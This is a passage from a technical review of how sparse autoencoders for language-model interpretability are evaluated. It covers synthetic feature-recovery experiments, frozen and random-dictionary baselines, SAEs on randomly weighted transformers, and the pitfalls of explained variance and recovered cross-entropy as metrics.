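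where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ fires and 0 otherwise, $c_i$ is a magnitude usually close to 1, and $f_i$ is a random direction. The features fired independently, as the early recovery theorems assume. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. Among 3,200 random latents, the best match for a given feature would typically reach only about 0.35, so chance matches do not inflate the count.

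In one version of the experiment, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found three, and Matryoshka found one. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features.

The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprising, since both minimise the same squared error and differ only in how they apply the budget of 20 latents. The number of active features per input varied with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so BatchTopK's flexible budget should have suited the data better. The authors suggest that TopK's rigid budget limits which other solutions the optimiser can reach, but they did not test this.

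An explained variance of 0.67 is weaker evidence here than it seems, because a dictionary of 3,200 random directions would reach about 0.63 by a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that each input activates the 20 directions with which it has the largest inner products, and that the coefficients are those inner products multiplied by one well-chosen factor. With so many directions in 100 dimensions, some always point roughly the same way as the input.

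The setting is also close to the limit of what any method could recover. A rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the study of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, is that identifying $k$ active features among $N$ known directions takes on the order of $k \ln(N/k)$ dimensions, times a constant that depends on the method. Here $20 \times \ln(3200/20)$ is about 101, and the activations have 100 dimensions. Even if an SAE had the true directions and activated the 20 latents with the largest inner products with the activation, typically only about seven of them would correspond to features that were present.

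TopK found nearly all the directions from the same data, which is good evidence against the objection that the other three designs failed because the task was nearly impossible. The rule of thumb behind that objection concerns which features are active on a single input, whereas an SAE can learn directions from millions of inputs even if it often misjudges individual ones. In a space this crowded, though, 20 active latents are enough for a wrong dictionary to reconstruct inputs fairly well, which helps to explain why explained variance was so uninformative.

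The clearest comparison between the two scores comes from the other version, where firing rates had a long tail, from about 6% of inputs down to three in a million. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, so that score alone gave no reason to prefer TopK, which recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7–9%.

The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, which makes the tie more striking. If they were exactly the most frequent ones, 43% of the features would account for nearly 99% of all firings, and 8% for about 55%. On a typical input, about nine of the 20 active features would then have no matching latent in the three weaker designs, compared with fewer than one in the TopK SAE. Every design largely failed to recover rare features. The most frequent features fire about 20,000 times as often as the rarest and contribute about 20,000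 times as much variance, so learning a rare one barely increases an SAE's explained variance.

The authors acknowledge that features in real networks do not fire independently, and argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. The other two experiments include correlations.

### Too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso removed the overlap between features and varied $L_0$. Their smallest example has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so the true $L_0$ is 2. One of them, $f_0$, tends to fire with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an $L_0$ of 2 learned all five directions perfectly.

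They then started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an $L_0$ of 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of $f_0$ but no component of one another. With negative correlations, these latents acquired negative components of $f_0$ instead. The loss itself favours the mixtures, through hedging. An unlucky starting point cannot explain them, because training began at the correct solution.

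In the larger version, with 50 orthogonal features and random correlations between them, the SAE again found the true features when its $L_0$ was set to the correct value, 11. At an $L_0$ of 5, every latent mixed components of several features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst affected. An $L_0$ of 18 did less harm. The SAE still learned mixtures, but many of its latents were correct.

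To see where a perfect dictionary would fall on the frontier, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand, with the true directions in both its encoder and its decoder, and varied only the number of latents it could activate. The trained SAE explained more variance than the hand-built one at every $L_0$ below 11, including 5. At an $L_0$ of 1 or 2, it explained more than twice as much, and its latents bore little resemblance to any true feature.

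The hand-built SAE has the right directions, and each of its latents stands for a single feature. One could object that neither dictionary is really correct here, because no SAE with an $L_0$ of 5 can describe an input with 11 active features. But for someone who wants to know what a latent represents, leaving features out, as the hand-built SAE does, is less of a problem than blending them together, as the trained SAE does. The trained SAE nevertheless does better on the frontier.

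In the same experiment, training on squared error did recover the true dictionary despite the correlations when the features were orthogonal and the width and $L_0$ were right. But the frontier doesn't show which $L_0$ is right, because explained variance keeps rising with $L_0$ until the reconstruction is perfect.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different indicator, based on the decoder directions instead of the reconstruction. They take the inner product of each activation with every latent's decoder direction, whether or not the latent is active. If each latent stands for one feature, most of these inner products should be near zero, because most features are absent from any one input. Latents that mix many features have larger inner products, since an input is likely to contain at least one of those features. To compute the indicator, they pool the inner products over a batch, sort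 them and take the value at a chosen rank beyond the plausible number of active features. In the 50-feature data, the indicator was lowest at an $L_0$ of 11, the correct value.

For language models, there is no known value to compare with. In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the indicator rose sharply once $L_0$ fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked near the same point. Many public SAEs have an $L_0$ below 100, so if the indicator is right, comparisons along the frontier often fall in the range where wrong dictionaries score better than correct ones. The paper does not treat the indicator as a perfect guide, however. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was so flat over a wide range that its lowest point was of little help, and the paper instead used the bend where the curve starts to rise.

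### Correlated and hierarchical features at a larger scale

*SynthSAEBench*, by the same two researchers, brings back overlap and adds language-like structure. About two-thirds of its features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time, so an input with "animal" can also have "dog" or "bird" but not both. Weak random correlations link features beyond the trees. Firing rates follow a power law, and the activations have roughly the same average length as those in a layer of Pythia-160M.

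The researchers trained five designs with 4,096 latents: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. They varied $L_0$ from 15 to 45 and repeated each run with five random seeds. They measured the matching score MCC and how well each latent detects its closest true feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings where the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent fires, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

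Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but poor explained variance. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs came in between on all three scores. The differences between seeds were mostly too small to see in the plots, so luck does not explain why the rankings differ. The pattern was the same when the researchers changed the strength of the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees. But when they made the features' magnitudes vary widely, plain ReLU SAEs had the best MCC.

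As the correlations between features grew stronger, explained variance rose and F1 fell slightly in every SAE design except Matryoshka. We would expect this if SAEs reduce their reconstruction error by mixing features that fire together.

The SAEs in this benchmark have a quarter of the latents needed to hold all the features, which could make the test unfair. The shortage does not by itself lower MCC, since a dictionary of 4,096 true directions would score 1, but it does encourage hedging. The researchers argue that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the number of features in the model, and that clean recovery under this shortage is the goal. The shortage cannot explain the failures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where the SAEs had one latent for every feature.

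The task was feasible. By the same rule of thumb as before, identifying 34 active features among 16,384 takes roughly 210 dimensions, and this benchmark has 768. A linear readout could also recover the features more accurately than the SAEs did. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best SAEs peaked at about 0.88.

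The evidence for Matryoshka's lead is weaker than the evidence for Matching Pursuit's failure. The generator puts most of its features in trees, which suits Matryoshka because that design encourages its innermost dictionary to learn general concepts. Matryoshka also comes last among the four designs that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests on this benchmark. In the table below, recovery is the average cosine similarity between best-matching learned and true directions.

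| Design | Explained variance, $L_0$ of 20 | Recovery, $L_0$ of 20 | Explained variance, $L_0$ of 100 | Recovery, $L_0$ of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The results may differ because the teams trained their Matryoshka SAEs differently. The innermost dictionary held half of all latents in one case and 128 of 4,096 in the other. *SynthSAEBench* also added a training term to revive latents that had stopped activating at each level. A ranking of designs on synthetic data depends on such details.

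*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents these figures as confirmation of its earlier result, but they are more favourable to explained variance than this description suggests. At an $L_0$ of 20, explained variance and recovery rank the four designs in the same order. At 100, only JumpReLU and BatchTopK swap places, and they are nearly tied on both scores. Explained variance identifies TopK as the best design here, which it failed to do on the long-tailed data. Its absolute level is still a poor guide to recovery. BatchTopK at an $L_0$ of 100 and TopK at 20 have almost the same explained variance, 0.891 and 0.897, but recoveries of 0.489 and 0.644.

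### How Matching Pursuit exploits overlapping features

To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well with such poor latents, *SynthSAEBench* varied the amount of superposition. It kept the number of features fixed and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces the features to overlap more. All SAEs had an $L_0$ of 25. For the other designs, explained variance fell as the overlap grew, which is expected when features interfere with one another. For Matching Pursuit, it rose, while MCC and F1 fell.

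This happens because Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, fitting each to what the earlier picks left over. Each new latent therefore corrects the errors of the earlier ones, whether or not it corresponds to a feature that is present. An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once, so it may activate several that overlap and account for the same part of the activation.

Each such correction removes more error in a crowded space. Among 4,096 random directions, the one best aligned with an arbitrary vector typically accounts for about 1% of the vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but more than 5% in 256. By a rough estimate, 25 successive picks would account for about 15% in the larger space and two-thirds in the smaller. A trained dictionary is not random, but it benefits from the same effect. The more directions there are per dimension, the less reconstruction depends on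 whether they are right. *SynthSAEBench* calls this overfitting to superposition noise, meaning the small accidental overlaps between unrelated features.

This result bears on the recovery theorems, which assume the best possible sparse code for every input. Matching Pursuit comes closer to that ideal than a one-step encoder does, but it did not learn better features. Its stronger search made up for wrong directions, so they raised the training loss less and training did less to correct them. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that this could be why SAEs with simple encoders have been so hard to beat in practice, despite their known theoretical limits. A new design can therefore improve on the frontier by searching better while learning a worse dictionary.

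### From synthetic data to language models

All three generators assume that features are linear directions, but some concepts in language models appear not to be. For example, researchers have found concepts arranged in a circle, which no single direction can represent. The assumption favors SAEs, which also represent features as linear directions, so nonlinear features cannot explain their failures on this synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* therefore treats its benchmark as a minimum requirement.

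That reasoning has a gap, because synthetic features could be harder to separate than real ones in other respects. The two generators with overlapping features place their directions without regard to which features fire together. In a language model, overlap between features that often fire together interferes with predictions, so training should tend to push those features apart and leave the overlap to features that rarely fire together. An SAE might then recover real features more easily than these experiments suggest. *SynthSAEBench* also acknowledges that nobody knows how many features a realistic imitation of a language model should have, or how strongly they should correlate.

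The recovery rates are therefore poor estimates of how many features an SAE finds in a real model. The finding that an SAE can explain more variance yet recover fewer features depends less on the exact rates, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that better reconstruction means better features. There is also some evidence that this result carries over to real language models, where Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs show the same opposite patterns.

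## Random and partly frozen dictionaries trained on real models

Researchers can run a null test without knowing a language model's true features. They prevent part of an SAE's learning, score the restricted SAE in the usual way and compare it with a normal one. If a high score is evidence of learned features, the restricted SAE should score much lower. If the scores are close, the normal SAE's high score is no evidence that it learned what the restricted one could not.

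If a score hardly changes when the dictionary is random or partly frozen, it is a poor test of whether an SAE has found the right features, though the normally trained SAE may still have learned correct features that the score doesn't detect. A sharp fall shows only that training contributed something, which could be a more efficient set of wrong directions. The conclusion also depends on how much learning the experiment actually prevented.

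### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Besides its synthetic experiments, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies null tests to two language models, Gemma-2-2B (layers 12 and 19) and Llama-3-8B (layer 16). Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics card. The Gemma dictionaries have 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activation. The paper compares normal SAEs with three baselines:

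- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary consists of random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns, so training can improve when each latent fires and how strongly.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent fires according to a fixed random projection of the activation. The decoder learns which direction to add when it does.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, both halves learn, but every decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

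The random directions are drawn either uniformly from all directions or from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real activations. The paper uses whichever worked better for each baseline, which was the Gaussian for the frozen decoder and the uniform distribution for the other two. The frozen decoder therefore starts with some information about the data, because its directions favour those in which activations vary most. For a BatchTopK SAE at layer 12, using the Gaussian instead of the uniform distribution raises the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

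The table gives the results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an $L_0$ of 160. Random guessing would score 0.5 on probing.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
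| Frozen encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents and used each description to classify 100 passages, half of which activated the latent. With BatchTopK, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 (0.87 in the abstract) and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Some of the baselines' best latents responded to abstract themes, such as future deadlines or words for kindness.

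According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these figures come from the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing but only 0.66 on probing.

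### Which scores react to freezing

Explained variance responds most consistently to freezing. Completely freezing the encoder or decoder lowered it by 0.24 to 0.38 across the three layers, excluding one run that failed. In the paper's tests over three random seeds, trained SAEs beat their frozen counterparts by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, but in only 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. On this evidence, explained variance, which measures only how well an SAE reconstructs its own input, distinguishes trained from frozen SAEs more reliably than two tests meant to provide an outside standard.

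Explaining more variance than a frozen SAE is only limited evidence that a fully trained SAE has found the right features. The fully trained SAE can use any dictionary that a frozen one has, and training minimises the error that explained variance measures. Unless the optimiser fails, it should therefore score higher whether or not its directions are correct. In the synthetic experiments, SAEs explained two-thirds of the variance with almost no true features, and they would presumably also have scored higher than frozen versions of themselves.

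Part of the contrast also comes from a difference in precision. Explained variance barely differs between seeds, whereas the probing accuracy of trained SAEs varies by around 0.03, so an experiment with three seeds can easily miss a real gap of a few hundredths. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin's audit of the benchmark suite that includes these tests, also found noise and weak discrimination in the suite's metrics.

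The paper points out another weakness of probing. The test picks the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands, and some of them will correlate with almost any concept by chance. When the classifier can use five latents, the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline grows from 0.01 to 0.05 in the table above. Across all the layers and designs, its lead with five latents is between 0.03 and 0.08.

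The causal-editing results are also hard to interpret because RAVEL gives equal weight to making the intended change and avoiding other changes, so an SAE whose edits had no effect would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The failed run, a frozen decoder on Llama, explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Scores in such a narrow range cannot show that frozen and trained SAEs are equally good. The test did separate them at layer 12, where trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the frozen decoder scored 0.55, not far above the score for edits with no effect.

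The paper's appendix also reports cross-entropy and KL divergence after substituting the reconstruction into the language model. KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones. The paper describes the damage from the frozen encoder and frozen decoder as modest. The soft-frozen decoder closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them, though ReLU is a lenient standard because of its shrinkage. Freezing either half loses about a quarter or more of the variance, so the model's predictions seem to depend fairly little on the lost part.

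Weak tests also undermine one of the paper's inferences. TopK SAEs recovered far more features than the other designs in its synthetic experiments, but on Gemma, frozen TopK SAEs scored about as well as the trained one. The same was true of BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The paper concludes that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the synthetic set-up. That may be right, but if these tests cannot distinguish learned directions from random ones, the trained TopK SAE could have found more true features and still scored about the same as the frozen versions.

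### How much a direction can learn within 37 degrees

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE, and the case against the standard scores depends heavily on it. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. A direction $w$ at that limit has the form

$$w = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u$$

where $s$ is the random start and $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to it, which training can choose freely. Over a third of the squared length of $w$ can thus be learned.

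*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* argues that such a dictionary cannot contain meaningful directions except by luck. It calculates that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but a latent can easily align with it partially. The closest of that many random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold for recovery in the paper's synthetic tests but far above chance.

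The paper also reports tests of stricter limits on BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12. The table includes the two extremes for comparison: a frozen decoder initialized from the same uniform distribution and an SAE with no limit.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest turn | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
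| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | any | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The authors emphasise that tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers explained variance but leaves probing and causal editing largely stable. However, letting each direction turn by just 18 degrees closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen decoder and the unrestricted SAE, and about 75% of the gap in causal editing. The objection that the soft-frozen decoder learns something real is therefore strong for those two scores. The table doesn't show whether the directions turn towards true features or only towards mixtures that reconstruct well.

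In probing, by contrast, the completely frozen decoder already does about as well as the soft-frozen ones. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire and how strongly. The encoder determines both, and it trains normally when the decoder is frozen. Of the three baselines, only the frozen encoder prevents the SAE from learning when its latents should fire. It is also the only one with poor interpretability scores, and it has the lowest probing accuracy at layer 12. The limit of 0.8 therefore makes the soft-frozen decoder a weak null for reconstruction and editing, and neither decoder baseline is a strict null for probing or interpretability.

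### The lazy-training hypothesis

The limit of 0.8 came from an observation about ordinary training. A JumpReLU SAE with an $L_0$ of 160 reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training steps and 0.82 after 10%, compared with 0.86 at the end. At those early points, most decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 or higher with their starting directions. The paper hypothesizes, without claiming to have confirmed it, that SAEs undergo lazy training, a term from deep learning theory for networks that fit their data while their parameters hardly move. The encoder would then mainly learn to select useful combinations from a large stock of nearly random directions, and the dictionary itself would learn little.

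By a rough estimate, a greedy search that picked 160 of 73,728 random directions, one at a time, could account for about 70% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector in 2,304 dimensions. An SAE's encoder selects directions less well than such a search, but real activations have more structure than arbitrary vectors.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compared the similarity between dictionaries trained from different random seeds with the similarity between random dictionaries. When training compute was limited, reconstruction could look converged while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level. Someone who stopped training when the loss levelled off could then have a dictionary that another seed would not reproduce.

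Both observations concern SAEs that were early in training or short of compute, so they support a modest version of the hypothesis, in which reconstruction improves first and the directions settle later. They do not show that the directions remain nearly random in a fully trained SAE. A cosine of 0.8 is also weak evidence that the directions barely changed, because the soft-frozen decoder improves substantially when allowed that much movement. In one synthetic experiment, TopK SAEs found nearly all the true directions from random starts, which is a further difficulty for the hypothesis.

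### Autoencoders on transformers with random weights

The frozen baselines restrict the SAE and leave the language model intact. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomized the language model's weights and trained the SAE normally. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared trained models with models whose weights were random. Each SAE had 64 latents per residual-stream dimension, allowed 32 active latents per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens.

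They used three kinds of random model. The first was Pythia before any training. In the second, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. The third was the same as the second, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the trained matrix that turns the final activation into predictions. As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, drawing a new random vector for each occurrence of each token, so that the same token had no consistent representation.

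To score interpretability, they gave a language model a latent's description and passages with some tokens marked, and asked whether the marks showed where the latent fired. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest models.

SAEs on random models also had explained variance and cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction that were broadly closer to those of SAEs on the trained model than to those of the control, which was often far worse. The scores were closer to the trained model's when the random weights had the same scale as the trained ones than when Pythia was at initialisation. A high explained variance therefore does not show that the language model has learned anything, let alone that the SAE has found what it learned.

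Heap and colleagues point out that recovered cross-entropy is not useful for this comparison. A random transformer predicts text very badly with or without the reconstruction, so there is no meaningful performance to recover. The score therefore depends more on the model's training than explained variance does.

Random weights can preserve sparse structure in their inputs. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same code $z$ and a different dictionary. Language provides sparse inputs because each position contains one token out of tens of thousands. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network can make its inputs easier to code sparsely, even when they are Gaussian noise. They leave open whether preserving or amplifying sparse structure matters more in random transformers.

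The latents fit this explanation. For each latent, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its strongest activations spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens. For example, a latent in layer 28 of a random model fired on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, a difference that the average interpretability score does not capture.

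In a random transformer, a latent for "lat" could be a true feature of the activations, because the identity of the current token may be most of what an activation contains. People can recognise such a latent, but it is not evidence of a learned computation, because the model has learned none. The experiment is therefore strongest as evidence against using these scores to show that latents correspond to variables the model has learned to use. It is weaker evidence about whether an SAE recovers the directions that generate its input.

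Heap and colleagues similarly conclude only that high average scores are insufficient proof that SAEs on trained models learn meaningful features. They do not claim that these SAEs fail to do so, and they recommend random models as a routine baseline. Their results may not carry over to every domain. They note that Karvonen and others had found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and suggest that useful chess concepts need not be sparse in the way that words are. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' results as valid but thought the automated interpretability method partly explained them.

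### Tests that can pass

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends that researchers proposing a new SAE design also train the three frozen baselines on the same data, with several seeds. They should score the baselines on every metric they use to argue that the SAE's features are meaningful, and report the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each one. The current version presents its results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. A summary posted with the first version was harsher, describing SAEs as "barely better than random baselines".

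In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs on the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and found that only two of the metrics they evaluated reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. The first measures how well a small group of latents together fires on the images with an attribute that people have labelled. The second uses pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, to check whether the matched latents switch on or off as they should. Because a larger dictionary offers more chance matches, they also subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

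An untrained SAE is a weaker baseline than one with a trained encoder or a partly trained dictionary, so we don't yet know whether these metrics would also separate trained SAEs from the frozen baselines. The metrics also require labelled attributes and controlled pairs of inputs.

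## Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Labelled attributes and controlled pairs of inputs take a lot of work to collect. Recovered cross-entropy also relies on something outside the autoencoder, the language model's predictions, but it needs only ordinary text. The experimenter picks one site in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 12, and replaces the activation at every token with its reconstruction. The model's average loss with these replacements is the spliced loss. Because attention lets each position use information from earlier ones, an error at one token can also worsen the predictions at later tokens.

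Cross-entropy, measured in nats, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Delisle and Tan report that splicing an SAE into GPT-2 raises the loss from 3.96 to 4.04 nats, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls by about 8%. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss rises by 0.24 nats and the typical probability falls by 21%.

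For a small reconstruction error $e$, a standard approximation gives the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much the output probabilities change when the activation moves a little in each direction. Reconstruction loss, $e^\top e$, counts every direction equally. Ordinary SAE training never uses $F$, so of the three scores, recovered cross-entropy is the furthest from what the SAE was trained to optimize.

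A high score shows that the reconstruction as a whole keeps most of the information the later layers use, provided the baseline is sensible. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) draws a stronger and less safe conclusion, that the SAE has captured the features most salient to the model's predictions.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 and a spliced loss of 3. If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 13, the SAE's score is

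$$\frac{13-3}{13-2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

Mean ablation, which replaces each activation with the average one, usually raises the loss less. If it gives a loss of 8, the same SAE scores 5/6, or 83%. Whichever baseline is used, the SAE's reconstruction lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 5%.

Zeroing the residual stream is an especially lenient baseline because it gives the later layers an input unlike anything in training. After zeroing, Gemma-7B has a loss of 19.59, far worse than the loss of about 12.5 from guessing uniformly among its roughly 256,000 tokens. Much of an SAE's score therefore comes merely from not making the model confidently wrong. An advantage of mean ablation is that its zero point matches that of explained variance, but researchers who use it must specify which data they averaged over.

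The baseline also distorts comparisons between sites. The 2024 preprint *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* lists losses for two SAEs with the same $L_0$ that reconstruct the outputs of MLPs, the feed-forward blocks in each layer, in Pythia-2.8B.

| | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 1.9698 | 1.9698 |
| Spliced loss | 1.9777 | 1.9774 |
| Loss after zeroing | 2.0098 | 2.1022 |
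| Recovered cross-entropy | 80% | 94% |

The two SAEs raise the model's loss by almost the same amount. Their scores differ by 14 points because the model depends more on the MLP in layer 20. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) warns that SAEs on the residual stream will tend to score higher than SAEs on a single attention layer or MLP, even when they raise the loss much more, and recommends reporting the raw losses as well.

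Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has argued that recovered cross-entropy is a worse metric than the raw loss because readers cannot judge it without knowing the original loss and the baseline, which papers do not always report. A researcher who co-wrote the Gated SAE paper largely agreed. He preferred mean ablation but said the paper had kept zero ablation for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic. He said the choice did not matter for the paper's purpose of comparing Gated SAEs with standard ones, and that the updated version would list all the losses.

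The defence is sound for comparisons within one site of one model, where the original and ablated losses are constants, so any baseline ranks the SAEs in the same order. It does not help a reader who takes 98% to mean that the SAE explains nearly everything. Zero ablation was still common in 2026, when *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used it, as did Brzozowski and Chung.

Differences between percentages close to 100 are also hard to see. An SAE that scores 99% increases the loss half as much as one that scores 98%, but the two nearly coincide on a linear plot. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* proposes plotting the increase in loss instead, divided by the increase that mean ablation causes. In one set of published results, Gated SAEs beat the baseline design on this measure, relative to sparsity, by a factor of about 2.7. In the discussion of that proposal, others recommended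 a logarithmic scale for the increase in loss.

### Loss as equivalent training compute

The loss can also be compared with that of a weaker language model. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that splicing their largest SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, even though the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. The choice of scale therefore affects how good a reconstruction appears.

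The two figures can both be true if loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, roughly the exponent in early studies of language-model scaling. A model trained with a tenth of the compute then has a loss $10^{0.05} \approx 1.12$ times as high. If the original loss is 2, the weaker model's loss is 2.24, which is 98% recovered against a zero-ablation loss of 13. In the earlier example, where the loss rose from 2 to 3 and the score was 91%, the spliced model would have the same loss as a model trained with about 1/3,300 of the compute.

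Under the same assumption, an increase in loss from 4.5 to 5.0 nats corresponds to an 8-fold reduction in compute, while an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 corresponds to a reduction of about 300-fold. Bushnaq made the general point that half a nat matters far more in a strong model than in a weak one. He guessed that most SAEs kept only 1–10% of the original model's effective compute, or less, but the estimate was rough and he found most papers' results hard to convert.

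The Gated SAE author objected that compute equivalence takes a lot of compute to calculate, because it requires a series of smaller models trained in a comparable way. He also objected that it doesn't by itself make scores comparable across sites, since splicing an SAE into one attention layer affects the loss much less than splicing one into the residual stream. The reply was that small models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that every reconstruction score has the second problem. The Gated SAE author then accepted that one could also rescale compute equivalence against an ablation.

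Neither scale measures the share of features that an SAE has found. A spliced model with the same loss as one trained on 10% of the compute has not necessarily lost 90% of its features, and the loss may rise only slightly even if the SAE has missed many features. Many mechanisms in a large model may matter only for rare predictions, so the model could lose most of them and still predict common tokens well.

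Errors that look small at one site can also compound. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, spliced several SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once. The loss was 3.55 nats with three SAEs and 7.83 with seven. Tracing how latents in one layer affect latents in another requires several SAEs to work together, and a high score for each SAE alone does not show that the SAEs can do so.

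### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Papers increasingly report KL divergence beside cross-entropy. Let $p(y)$ be the original model's probability for token $y$ and $\hat p(y)$ its probability with the reconstruction in place. If $q(y)$ is the true distribution of the next token, the two kinds of damage are

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{CE}} = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{\hat p(y)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{\hat p(y)}$$

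The increase in cross-entropy and the KL divergence differ only in how they weight the changes in the tokens' log probabilities. Cross-entropy weights each change by how often the token really comes next, which experimenters estimate from the text, while KL divergence weights it by the probability the original model gave that token. The two agree on average if the original model's probabilities are perfectly accurate.

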